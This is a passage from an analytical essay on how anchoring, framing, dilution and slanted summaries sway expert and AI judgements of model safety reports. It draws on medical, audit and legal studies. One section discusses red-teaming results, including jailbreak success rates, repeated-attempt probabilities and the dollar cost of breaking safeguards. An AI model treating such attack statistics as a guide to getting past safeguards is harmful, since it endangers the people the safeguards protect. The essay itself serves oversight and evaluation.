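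Even that is probably too optimistic, because the calculation assumes that both directors read the same evidence and give it equal weight. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* reports three experiments in which physicians worked through cases online. Those who were more certain at the start asked for less information, judged new information with more bias and changed their diagnosis less often when it didn't fit. An early list of possible diagnoses, intended to make physicians more open-minded, had no significant effect overall, and there was some evidence that a list containing the most likely diagnosis just confirmed what they already thought. A director who trusts the developer's verdict might likewise never read the chapter with the bad finding.

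The auditors' experiment can't settle this, because every participant saw the outside advisers' 45% before the other evidence. The closest test of an early summary is still Wang and colleagues' shopping experiment, in which an AI summary had more influence when people read it before the reviews. A verdict that comes last may also be persuasive. Sheikh and Sunstein (2019) found in *Respecting autonomy* that medical advice was more effective when the information came before the expert's opinion. So moving the verdict to the end would not necessarily make readers judge more independently, unless they had already recorded their own view.

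Recording a view early can also bias the final judgement. Otgaar and colleagues cite a study in which students acting as jurors gave tentative verdicts that affected their final ones. In the audit experiments, people who gave an estimate after every item showed recency effects most consistently. The earlier suggestion that board members write down a percentage after each packet partly avoids this problem, because each packet covers a different risk. But a member who kept a running estimate of whether the model was safe overall would be doing what the Spanish auditors did, and could give the last packet too much weight.

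Of the methods that reduced order effects, requiring written reasons seems the most likely to work for a long report, because it doesn't depend on the order in which people read it. A director who must explain why a successful attack doesn't change the decision has to find that result and weigh it against the evidence for the safeguards. Dates also work well for long reports, for the same reason. Groups are less certain to help. Ahlawat's groups could plausibly remember a short case between them, but five directors who have each read only the executive summary can't remind one another of results that appear only in the full report.

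## Do headline scores and wording change expert judgement?

Even when a release board reads the evidence in a sensible order and writes down its reasons, somebody else has chosen the numbers and phrases it reads, such as "5.7%", "four times as often" or "low". Experiments with auditors, judges and doctors show that these choices can change professionals' estimates and sometimes their decisions. Many of the effects are larger than the differences between models that boards have to judge.

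### Anchoring on a headline score

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic anchoring experiment in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel had stopped at 10 and 45 when it had stopped at 65, according to the account in *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?*

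Joyce and Biddle (1981), in *Anchoring and Adjustment in Probabilistic Inference in Auditing*, studied auditors, who make estimates for a living. They asked some auditors whether serious fraud by executives occurred at more than 10 in every 1,000 companies audited by the big accounting firms, and asked others whether it occurred at more than 200. Every auditor then estimated the true number. *Heuristics in corporate decision making* reports that the auditors asked about 10 gave estimates about a third as large as those asked about 200. Bazerman, in *Judgment and Decision Making*, describes a classroom version in which the estimates of the group given 10 were about half as large as those of the group given 200. Most people in the class thought that 10 was too low or that 200 was too high, and most denied that the number had affected them.

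*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, the largest review of this research, combines 2,601 results. On average, high and low anchors moved people's estimates apart by 0.825 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, someone who saw the high anchor would give a larger estimate than someone who saw the low anchor about 72% of the time. The effect remained large after a correction for unpublished studies. It was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number, or when people happened to see a number without comparing it to anything.

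The evidence for anchoring is strongest when the anchor is neither random nor incidental, as is the case with a headline score. But the score is also real information, and a director who becomes more worried after reading a high one may be reasoning well. The mistake is to remain influenced by the score after learning that it measured something else. For example, a director who had read Google's first score of 0.15 for AI research ability might still think the model was poor at AI research after the company recalculated the score as 0.72.

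Courts provide the best evidence on consequential decisions. In *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues combined 29 studies of prison sentences and damages, with 8,549 participants. Judgments made after high and low anchors differed by 0.91 standard deviations, or 0.62 after a correction for publication bias. In some of these experiments, participants gave longer sentences when the prosecutor demanded more, even though they knew that the demand was random. That is hard to reconcile with the weak effect of random numbers in the larger review. Perhaps people give a number more weight when it comes from a prosecutor than when it comes from a spun wheel. If so, they might also give more weight to a number from a model's developer.

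Psychologists disagree about how anchors work. Some think people look for facts that would make the number correct, and that these facts dominate their thinking. Others think the anchor changes only how people use the response scale, so they write down a different number without believing anything different. If the second theory is right, a headline score could shift a board's percentages without making its members any more or less worried. That shift would still matter under a rule that triggers when the median estimate passes 25%.

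William Kinney and Wilfred Uecker found that auditors anchored on the values in a client's own books when judging whether those values looked right. They therefore stressed the importance of forming an expectation without considering the books. A director could do the same with a system card by writing down, before seeing any score, which results would be reassuring and which would be alarming.

### Survival and mortality

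Unlike anchoring, which adds a number, framing can change a judgement without adding any information. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) asked people to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Surgery offers better long-term survival, but some patients die during or soon after the operation. The participants were 238 patients with other chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians. Some read the probability of living and others the probability of dying.

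All three groups found surgery substantially more attractive when they read the chances of living rather than the chances of dying. Kahneman later reported in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that 84% of the physicians chose surgery when they read that 90% of patients survived the first month, and 50% chose it when they read that 10% died. Any physician could work out that the two statements are equivalent. But the physicians were imagining themselves as the patients, so the experiment does not show how they would advise somebody else.

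Tversky and Kahneman's best-known framing problem concerns a disease that will kill 600 people. Most people choose a programme that saves 200 for certain over one with a one-third chance of saving everybody. When the same programmes are described by how many people will die, most choose the gamble over the certain loss of 400. In 2014 Richard Klein and colleagues repeated this experiment with more than 6,000 people in the Many Labs project and found an effect about half the original size.

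A release decision has a similar structure, because a delay brings fairly certain losses and a release is a gamble. A board that reads about the customers it will "lose" by waiting may accept more risk than one that reads about the customers it would "gain" by releasing now. This extrapolates from the disease problem, and real boards discuss options in both ways, but it suggests that the framing of the delay deserves as much scrutiny as the framing of the danger.

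### Relative and absolute risk

The same change in risk can also look larger or smaller depending on the units used, such as the relative and absolute effects that CONSORT requires. If a drug cuts the share of people who break a hip within three years from 10% to 5%, the relative reduction is 50% and the absolute reduction is five percentage points. The number needed to treat is 20, meaning doctors would need to treat 20 people to prevent one fracture.

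This example comes from Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a 2011 review of 35 studies. The table gives the average differences between formats, measured in standard deviations. A positive figure means people understood the first format better, thought the benefit was larger with it, or found it more persuasive.

| Formats compared | Understanding | Perceived size | Persuasiveness |
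|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reduction and absolute reduction | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Relative reduction and number needed to treat | 0.73 | 1.15 | 0.65 |
| Absolute reduction and number needed to treat | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.05 |

The review found that people understood relative and absolute reductions about equally well but found relative reductions considerably more persuasive. A reader can therefore understand a figure and still be swayed by whether it is relative or absolute. The results did not differ between health professionals and consumers. None of the studies included policymakers or measured what people went on to do.

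A study of general practitioners, *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking*, shows that wording can greatly change their answers. The doctors were asked to imagine being a 55-year-old woman who could take a drug to lower her risk of dying from heart disease. When told that the drug would cut this risk over ten years by 50%, 68% said they would take it. When told that it would raise the chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, 18% said they would.

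This gap is not purely a framing effect, because only the second question gave the starting risk, which was 2%. A doctor who accepted a drug that "halves" an unknown risk but rejected one that lowers the risk by one in a hundred was being consistent. The relative figure did harm mainly by leaving out the starting risk.

The same problem arises when AI developers test whether a model helps novices with a dangerous task. "The model doubled the novices' success rate" could describe an increase from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%. A developer could report the first result as a doubling to sound cautious, or as a rise of one percentage point to sound reassuring. Readers need the success rates with and without the model to judge whether its help matters.

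For diagnostic and screening tests, Cochrane found that people understood counts of cases better than percentages, by 0.69 standard deviations. Counts could also help people judge automated monitors, which screen requests much as a medical test screens patients. Suppose 100 of every million requests are dangerous, and a monitor flags 99% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the rest. It then flags 99 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one alert in a hundred is real, which is easy to miss in the percentages. A board that saw the counts would want to know who reviews the alerts.

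### One safeguard result in four forms

A real result from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, illustrates several of these effects. Gray Swan attacks models with prompts designed to get past their safeguards and publishes the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For prompts seeking help with chemical weapons, that chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

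Most attackers can try again. If each attempt has the same chance of success, p, and no attempt affects another, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one break is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 13% | 44% |
| 50 | 51% | 95% |
| 100 | 76% | 99.7% |

Gemini's safeguards look four times as weak after one attempt and only 1.3 times as weak after a hundred, when both models would probably have given way. A developer could honestly report the same test in any of these four ways:

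| Wording | Likely impression |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards withstood 98.6% of attempts and Gemini 4 Neon's withstood 94.3%. | Both models are well protected and much alike. |
| Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards broke about four times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra's. | Gemini is unsafe, and GPT's own rate is unknown. |
| In 1,000 attempts, about 14 would break GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards and about 57 would break Gemini 4 Neon's. | Breaks are uncommon but certain to happen at scale. |
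| If attempts were independent, ten of them would have a 13% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards at least once and a 44% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon's. | A persistent attacker has a fair chance against either. |

The fourth wording is closest to the question a board should ask, but it assumes independence, which is doubtful. In Gray Swan's public contest that November, 4,508 people sent about 5.7 million messages and broke safeguards 157,308 times. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, broke any safeguards, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Some of the others may have given up early, but this concentration still suggests that a few people were more skilled or had found prompts that worked repeatedly.

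Differences in skill between attackers change the result even when the average success rate stays the same. Suppose one attacker in ten has a 14% chance of success per attempt and the other nine have none. The average is still 1.4%. After ten attempts, the skilled attacker has a 78% chance of success, while the average across all ten attackers is about 8%, lower than the 13% in the table. The formula would overstate the danger from a random attacker and badly understate the danger from a capable one, whom a chemical weapons safeguard most needs to stop.

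The assumption also fails because attackers learn from refusals, which makes later attempts more likely to work. If a developer closes accounts after repeated attacks, later attempts become less likely to work. The rate may also change over time. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same biology prompts on different days.

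The research organisation FAR.AI avoids some of these problems by measuring in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI's testers estimated the cost of reliably breaking a model's safeguards. In July, the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. A cost estimate allows for an attacker who learns and tries again, and directors have a sense of what $300 means. The cost can also fall overnight if someone publishes a working method.

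### What readers think "low" means

Risk reports usually give their overall verdicts in words, which leave even more room for interpretation. In 1951 US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped lead the work, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but a State Department official took the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent learned this, he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, and their answers ranged from a 20% chance to an 80% chance.

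Readers can misinterpret probability words even when a published scale defines them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "very unlikely" as a probability below 10% and "unlikely" as one below 33%. In 2014, David Budescu and colleagues gave sentences from IPCC reports to members of the public in 24 countries. Readers' interpretations were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They were closer to the official meaning when the sentence included the numerical range beside the word.

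These were ordinary readers, and people who work with a scale every day may apply it more consistently. But Kent's colleagues were experts who had written the sentence together, and they still disagreed about what it meant. A board therefore cannot assume that its members agree on what "low" means just because nobody has objected. Before the discussion, each member could take about a minute to write down privately the percentage they think the word stands for.

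Even a percentage is ambiguous unless the report states its unit and period, such as per model or per year. A 2% chance of catastrophe per model and a 2% chance per year sound alike. But if a company released five models a year and each carried an independent 2% risk, the formula from the Gray Swan example gives a risk of almost 10% a year. When Anthropic moved its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", readers could not tell whether the estimated risk had doubled or grown tenfold, because neither rating has a number attached.

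### "No evidence that it can" and "cannot rule out that it can"

Some phrases also determine what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose testers ask a model to complete a dangerous laboratory plan 20 times and it fails every time. From the same result, the developer can truthfully write "we found no evidence that it can do this" and a critic can truthfully write "we cannot rule out that it can".

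Both can be right, because a model with a true success rate of 14% would still fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). At the usual 5% threshold, the test therefore rules out only success rates above 14%. After 300 failures in a row, that limit would fall to about 1%. These limits apply only to the model as the testers prompted it, and better elicitation could reveal an ability that repeating the same test would miss.

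The two sentences support opposite decisions because they put the burden of proof on different people:

- If the company will release a model unless someone shows that it is dangerous, "no evidence" settles the matter and the model goes out.
- If the company will add safeguards or wait unless someone shows that the model is safe, "cannot rule out" settles it and the model stays in.

The choice of rule also changes a developer's incentive to test thoroughly. Under the first rule, a short or weak test benefits the developer because it is unlikely to find anything. Under the second, a weak test leaves the model restricted. This is a good argument for the second rule when the possible harm is severe and irreversible and only the developer can run the tests.

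The objection to "We cannot rule it out" is that it is true of every model, including harmless ones, because no finite test can rule out an ability completely. A company that took the phrase literally could never release anything. Replacing both sentences with a limit set in advance would leave neither party much to gain from its choice of words. For example, if a board has agreed that a success rate above 5% would be dangerous, the developer can report that 20 failures are too few to exclude a rate that high.

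A positive finding leaves less room for this argument. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra states that the model "meets our Critical threshold" for cybersecurity, then explains in one sentence what the model can do with the right tools and access, so readers know what the company believes and what follows from it.

Readers' starting assumptions also affect their judgement. In *Analysis of Auditors' Perceptions and Over‐reliance on Negative Information*, Morris (1993) found that auditors started from a negative view and relied too heavily on bad news, while students did not start from a negative view. A board with auditors' habits might be sceptical of a "no evidence" finding that a board of people who had spent a year building the model might accept with relief.

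### Irrelevant detail

Long reports also create a problem that psychologists call the dilution effect, in which irrelevant information weakens the influence of relevant information. Suppose a director rates each finding in a system card from 0 (harmless) to 10 (alarming) and takes a rough average. Two serious findings, rated 8 and 9, average 8.5. If the director then reads four irrelevant findings and rates each of them 5, the average falls to about 6.2, even though the model is no safer.

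Richard Nisbett and colleagues demonstrated in 1981 that adding irrelevant facts to relevant ones can make people's judgements less extreme, an effect called dilution. Karl Hackenbrack found the same effect in 1992 among auditors judging how exposed a company was to fraudulent reporting.

Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier (2017), in *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors’ Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode*, looked for a way to reduce the effect. They gave auditors three relevant facts about possible management fraud, asked for a judgement, then added three irrelevant facts and asked again. Any change between the two judgements was dilution. Working with counts of companies instead of probabilities reduced dilution but did not eliminate it. The improvement was clearest when the irrelevant facts flattered the company, which is useful because people who commit fraud have a motive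 to supply flattering facts.

Much of a system card is flattering and irrelevant in this sense. A model's gains in coding or its politeness in ordinary conversation have little to do with whether a determined attacker can get weapons instructions from it. If dilution affects directors as it does auditors, a developer could make a bad result seem milder by adding pages of accurate but irrelevant favourable results. Completeness rules such as STREAM's might unintentionally have the same effect.

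One explanation of dilution, which would make it less worrying, is that participants use irrelevant facts because they assume an experimenter would only tell them things that matter. Eilifsen and colleagues doubt that this applies to auditors, who sort relevant from irrelevant evidence every day. It might apply well to directors, who could reasonably assume that the company put something in a safety report because it bears on safety.

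Deciding what is irrelevant can also be hard. Seven experienced audit managers who rated 41 possible signs of fraud for the experiment did not always agree on which ones were informative. AI evaluators would probably disagree more, because they have seen far fewer disasters. Giving directors a separate packet on each risk may be safer than deleting material.

Requiring written reasons reduced order effects, but it is less likely to stop irrelevant information from diluting judgements. Two 1997 studies, one by Vicky Hoffman and James Patton and the other by Steven Glover, found that this dilution was as strong when auditors had to account for their judgements as when they did not. A director preparing to defend a decision may even try harder to use everything in the report, whether or not it is relevant.

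### Experience, stakes and several formats at once

Experience protects against some of these effects more than others. In a 1999 study by Sandra Shelton, irrelevant information diluted the judgements of senior audit managers and partners less than those of more junior auditors. In the legal experiments, the gap between judgements made after high and low anchors was 0.84 standard deviations for professionals and 0.94 for lay people, a difference that could be due to chance. Survival and mortality wording affected physicians too, and in Cochrane's review, presenting results as relative risk swayed professionals as much as everyone else.

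Experience may help most when people know from practice what a plausible number looks like. *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully* describes experiments in which training people at an estimation task made them less susceptible to anchors. *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision* reports that in price negotiations, more precise numbers influence amateurs more, but very precise ones can backfire with experts. An evaluator who has run the same virology test on 30 models might likewise distrust a score reported to two decimal places from 40 questions. A director with a background in finance lacks that experience and may find the decimals reassuring.

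Higher stakes reduce some effects but not others. In the fifty-year review, incentives for accuracy were among the conditions that weakened anchoring. But Bystranowski and colleagues also cite studies of real court rulings that point to anchoring, even though the stakes for the defendant are serious. The judge does not bear the consequences of the sentence, and similarly, most of the people a dangerous model could harm are not on the board.

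Showing several formats side by side does not always cancel out their effects. In legal experiments that compared seeing an anchor with seeing none, the anchor's effect fell from 0.63 to 0.40 standard deviations when an opposing number accompanied it. Experiments that compared high anchors with low ones showed no such reduction. Presutti (1995), in *Anchor and adjustment heuristic effect on audit judgement*, found that giving auditors the previous year's figures made them less confident in the error rate from the current sample, and so less anchored to it. Including an earlier model's score in a system card might likewise make readers less anchored to the current score, but it risks hiding gradual drift.

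Some evidence supports reporting risk levels both with and without an intervention. Earlier reviews cited in *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction on Decisions* found that people judged a treatment's effect more accurately when shown the percentages with and without treatment than when shown a relative reduction. A developer could likewise report novices' success rates with and without a model.

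Mazur and Hickam (1990), in *Treatment Preferences of Patients and Physicians*, showed patients both survival and mortality figures for one month, one year and five years. The patients chose as if they had seen only the mortality figures. A board that read "withstood 98.6% of attempts and failed against 1.4%" might therefore respond mainly to the failures. Printing both figures would then push readers towards caution instead of leaving them neutral, though that may be the better error for a decision about chemical weapons.

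## Do slanted summaries mislead expert readers and AI readers?

A summary can mislead even when all its figures are correct, for example by emphasizing a secondary result and omitting the main one. Medical researchers have studied this kind of spin closely, partly because many doctors read only a paper's abstract. System cards could mislead executives and AI systems in the same way.

### Spin in medical abstracts

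*Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* (Khan, Lateef and colleagues, 2019) looked for spin in 93 reports published in six leading journals between 2015 and 2017. No trial had a statistically significant main result, meaning the difference between the treatments could easily have been due to chance. Khan and colleagues still found spin in favour of the treatment in 57% of the abstracts and 67% of the main texts. In 28% of the abstracts, they found it in both the results and the conclusions.

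The table gives some of the forms they found, with invented equivalents from a report on an AI model's safeguards.

| Form of spin | Abstracts (of 93) | Invented equivalent in a safety report |
|---|---|---|
| Concluding only that the treatment works | 17 | The summary praises a new filter and leaves out that it did not reduce successful attacks overall. |
| Emphasising a significant secondary result | 13 | The summary reports that attackers got shorter answers, when they got just as many. |
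| Emphasising a significant result in one subgroup | 10 | The summary reports fewer successful attacks in English, when the total across all languages did not change. |
| Treating the lack of a clear difference as proof of equality | 9 | A small trial finds no significant difference between novices with and without the model, and the summary concludes that the model gives them no advantage. |
| Admitting the main result but emphasising another | 9 | The summary mentions that the main test was inconclusive, then dwells on a record refusal rate. |
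| Comparing patients only with their own earlier condition | 8 | Attacks succeed less often after a filter update, but they also succeed less often on a model without the update. |
| Ruling out a side effect on weak evidence | 2 | Testers see no sabotage in 50 sessions, and the summary concludes that the model does not sabotage work. |

Most of this spin was mild, and only five abstracts had conclusions that ignored the main result, expressed no uncertainty and did not call for further trials. Spin may be worse in other fields. Chiu, Grundy and Bero (2017), in *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, reviewed 35 earlier reports and found severe spin in the conclusions of 30% of abstracts on trials with nonsignificant results.

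Khan and colleagues deliberately chose trials with disappointing results, so their 57% figure does not describe medical papers in general. Across the studies Chiu and colleagues reviewed, the share of trial abstracts with spin ranged from about 10% to 84%, and it seemed higher when the main result was nonsignificant. If the same pattern holds for system cards, readers have the most reason to look for spin where a test went badly or gave no clear answer.

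Spin often enters when a writer condenses the main text. Chiu and colleagues describe one sample of wound care trials in which at least one nonsignificant result appeared in 74% of the main texts but only 28% of the abstracts.

A profit motive doesn't fully explain slanted summaries either. Khan and colleagues found no link between spin and either industry funding or researchers' conflicts of interest, and Chiu and colleagues found the wider evidence on funding inconclusive. An outside evaluator with no stake in a model might therefore slant a summary too, perhaps to make months of work sound more conclusive.

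Spin is probably harder to identify in a system card than in a medical paper. Medical researchers normally name a main outcome before the trial begins, so a reader can tell when the abstract emphasizes a different one. AI developers often run dozens of tests without saying which matters most. If a summary leads with the most reassuring result, critics can object to the choice, but they can't show that it departs from an earlier commitment.

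### Two trials with medical experts

Finding spin in a report doesn't show that it misleads anyone. Of the 35 reports that Chiu and colleagues reviewed, only three measured its effect on readers. One was a 2014 randomised trial by Isabelle Boutron and colleagues, which Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Caught in the Web of Words*.

Boutron and colleagues removed the spin from 30 abstracts of cancer trials with nonsignificant main results. They kept each rewritten abstract within 25 words of its original length and hid the treatments' names. Experts in cancer research read abstracts with or without spin and rated how beneficial the treatment would be, from 0 to 10. Ratings were 0.71 points higher with spin (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35), so the true effect could be tiny or more than a full point.

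The experts rated the trials with spin as less rigorous and less important, but still thought the treatments were more beneficial. They may have sensed that something was wrong with the trials without correcting their view of the treatments. Similarly, a director could complain that a system card reads like marketing and still be too reassured by it.

The DOCTOR trial of 2017 ("Do Overstated Conclusions Trick Our Readers?") had a different result. *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* (Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues, 2019) summarises the trial and analyses its data further. In the trial, 567 Japanese primary care physicians each read an abstract whose conclusion either matched the findings or overstated them, and rated the conclusion's validity from 0 to 10.

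If an original abstract had not reported the main result properly, the researchers added it to the methods and results sections so that participants could check the conclusion. With that information, the physicians as a group judged the abstracts soundly whether or not the conclusion was overstated.

| | Boutron and colleagues | DOCTOR |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Cancer clinicians and researchers | Primary care physicians in Japan |
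| Main result in the slanted abstract | As the original writers had presented it | Added wherever the original had not reported it properly |
| Question | How beneficial is the treatment? | How valid is the conclusion? |
| Finding | Spin raised the rating by 0.71 points | Overstatement did not mislead the group overall |

The most useful explanation for the difference is that the DOCTOR physicians could compare the claim with the main result a few lines above it. They typically spent under three minutes on the task, so the check was quick. In a system card, the same check might mean comparing a claim on page 2 with a test on page 120, and few people will do that for every claim.

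But a nearby result isn't always enough. One of Boutron's abstracts with spin compared two breast cancer drugs and included the main result, which showed no significant difference in how soon the disease got worse. Its conclusion described the new drug as "at least as effective" as the other, while the rewritten version concluded that the drug "was not more effective". Both descriptions appeared near the same number, so a reader who couldn't interpret it would still have depended on the words.

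Participants in the two trials also answered different questions. Asking people whether a conclusion is valid encourages them to check it, while asking whether a treatment works lets them take the conclusion as given. A release board might get some of the same benefit by asking "Does this result support this sentence?" before asking whether the model is safe.

The rewritten cancer abstracts also sometimes contained extra facts. The neutral version of the breast cancer abstract gave death rates that the original had omitted, 35.4% with the new drug and 33.5% with the other. Some of the 0.71-point difference may therefore reflect missing information instead of wording. Either explanation gives developers a reason to state the main result in plain words beside the claim. Neither trial varied the distance between the result and the claim, so how close they need to be is unknown.

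### Which doctors accepted the overstated conclusions

The DOCTOR physicians did well as a group, but 127 of the 286 who read an overstated conclusion (44%) did not properly assess it. Tsujimoto and colleagues counted an assessment as proper if the physician rated the conclusion's validity below 5.

Physicians who had practised for longer were worse at judging overstated abstracts. Those who accepted the overstated conclusion were on average 19.4 years past graduation, compared with 15.8 years for those who marked it down. After adjustment for other characteristics, each extra decade reduced the odds of a proper assessment by about a third. Tsujimoto and colleagues state the opposite in one sentence of their discussion, but their results tables and conclusion both support this finding.

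The cause may be training rather than age. Japan introduced a standard medical curriculum in 2001 and made training in appraising evidence compulsory, so younger physicians were more likely to have had it as students. An AI company's senior directors could have the same disadvantage if they built their careers before anyone ran dangerous-capability evaluations.

Physicians who had led clinical research were much better at marking down overstated conclusions, but they also marked down accurate ones. The table shows how many rated a conclusion 5 or higher out of 10.

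| | Accepted an overstated conclusion | Accepted an accurate conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Had led clinical research | 33% | 50% |
| Had not led clinical research | 51% | 63% |

The gap between the two columns is 17 points in the first row and 12 in the second. If research experience had mainly improved the physicians' ability to tell good conclusions from bad ones, the gap would be much wider in the first row than in the second, so much of the apparent skill was general distrust. A board of sceptical researchers would offer some protection against a slanted summary, but it might also hold back models whose developers had described them fairly.

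Neither attending a workshop on evidence-based medicine nor reading at least five abstracts in the past month made a detectable difference to how well physicians did. This analysis was exploratory, and only about 11% of the physicians invited had responded. Physicians who volunteer for a study about reading research are probably keener readers than most, so the average physician might accept overstated conclusions even more often.

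### From the abstract to the news

Spin in a summary can also reach people who never see the original. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues, 2012) followed 70 medical trials from the published paper to the press release and, for 41 of them, to a news story.

Spin appeared in 93% of press releases when the abstract's conclusion contained it, and in 17% when it didn't. Of the 41 trials with news coverage, 24 had abstracts without spin. Press releases introduced spin for only three of those 24, and all three news stories repeated it. Journalists and press officers therefore mostly passed on spin that was already in the abstract.

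Yavchitz and colleagues also had separate pairs of assessors judge each treatment, one pair from the full paper and the other from the press release. Assessors who read the papers considered 54% of the treatments beneficial, compared with 79% for those who read the press releases. Only 10 of the 70 press releases mentioned any limitations of the study.

This study compared documents without randomising readers, so it can't establish how much of the overestimation came from spin. Small trials had more spin in their press releases and more exaggerated benefits, but other weaknesses of small trials could have contributed to the exaggeration. In 2019, Boutron and colleagues published three randomised trials that tested readers directly. Patients and caregivers rated treatments roughly two points more beneficial on a 0–10 scale when a news story contained spin. The effect was larger than the 0.71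 points among cancer experts, though the news stories also differed in other ways from the abstracts the experts read.

If AI news works similarly, correcting a system card's summary before release would do more good than correcting it afterwards. Journalists write most of their stories on the first day, and a correction two weeks later won't change what their readers remember.

### Spin and AI readers

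Yun and colleagues gave Boutron's 30 pairs of abstracts to 22 language models and asked them the same questions. They tested general models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and models specialised in medicine. These models are now old, and better ones may behave differently.

All 22 models were more susceptible to spin than the human experts. On average, the models rated a treatment 3.38 points more beneficial when the abstract contained spin, compared with 0.71 points for the experts. Medical models had no consistent advantage.

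Most of the models could recognise spin when Yun and colleagues asked them to look for it. They classified 67% of the abstracts correctly on average, where guessing would give 50%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97%. But even the models that were best at detecting spin gave much higher ratings to treatments described with it. An AI system asked whether a model is safe may therefore be swayed by a slanted summary, even if it could identify the slant when asked to.

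One example involves a test for early signs of cervical cancer. The version with spin emphasised women with mildly abnormal results, among whom the new method found more cases. The neutral version gave the result for everyone, 21.8% with the new method and 19.9% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o Mini rated the method's benefit at 7 out of 10 for the version with spin and 3 for the neutral one. Some difference in ratings was reasonable because the two versions reported different facts, but the facts in the slanted version did not justify a 7.

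The models' rewrites of the abstracts also kept the spin. Yun and colleagues asked all 22 models for a plain-language summary that a ten-year-old could follow, then had three models rate the treatments using only those summaries. The ratings were 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract contained spin. No people rated the summaries, and the three rating models were themselves susceptible to spin, so these figures don't measure how far a patient would be misled. They do suggest that asking an AI system for simpler language won't remove a slant. It may make the slant harder to notice, since a simple summary leaves out most of the numbers that could expose it.

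Yun and colleagues then tried several ways to reduce the effect. They repeated the tests on 150 abstracts from other medical fields, using GPT-4o to write the neutral versions. The table shows how many points spin added to the average rating of a treatment's benefit.

| Information or instruction given to the model | Cancer abstracts | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| The abstract alone | 3.38 | 1.99 |
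| The model's own earlier verdict on whether the abstract contained spin | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| The correct answer on whether it contained spin | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| An instruction to look for spin first and then rate the treatment | 1.14 | Some reduction |

Having the models look for spin first worked best on the cancer abstracts, but spin still affected them more than it affected the human experts. Giving the models the correct label worked best on the wider set, but people who use AI to read system cards will rarely have that label. The results for the wider set are also less reliable, because a model wrote the neutral versions and may not have removed all the spin.

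### Earlier scores and AI judges

Developers now often use a language model to grade other models' answers, and this judge may see a previous grade before giving its own. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the previous grade affects the judge's, much as a first number can anchor a person's estimate.

Researchers asked eight models to score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a previous score, which the researchers had chosen at random from below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models gave the same texts lower scores than they did without this information. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41. The share of texts that Claude passed fell by 22 percentage points.

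Model size did not predict how much an earlier score would affect a model's own scores. Scores from the largest and middle-sized Llama models barely changed, while those from the smallest changed by a quarter of a point. For GPT-4.1 on one creative writing task, the presence of an earlier score mattered much more than its value. The model gave an average of 5.00 with no earlier score and 4.36 with one, and it made almost no difference whether that score was 1 or 3.9. Telling the model that someone had already failed the text may have been enough to lower its score.

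Wrong labels had a similar effect. Kapetanovic and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 222 marketing messages that another AI system had wrongly classified. GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of the errors when it could not see the wrong labels and 11% when it could. On another 219 messages, showing it a wrong label cut its accuracy from 76% to 68%.

An AI reader that starts with a developer's "low" rating might therefore be less likely to disagree with it. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the main experiment used only bad earlier scores. It showed that an unfavourable grade can lower a judge's score, but did not test whether a favourable one can raise it. The prompt also contained other details, such as the number of attempts, so the earlier score may not account for the whole effect.

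### Search order and suggested answers

Order has more influence when an AI agent searches for documents, because the agent has to decide which ones to open. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested ten models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on questions about invented people and events.

One question was who had directed a fictional symposium in 2003. Three documents in the collection supported the right person and two supported the wrong one. The first page of search results always showed one document supporting each person and one irrelevant document. Xiao and Yu changed only which of the two names came first. The agent could search or open a document up to three times in total before it had to answer.

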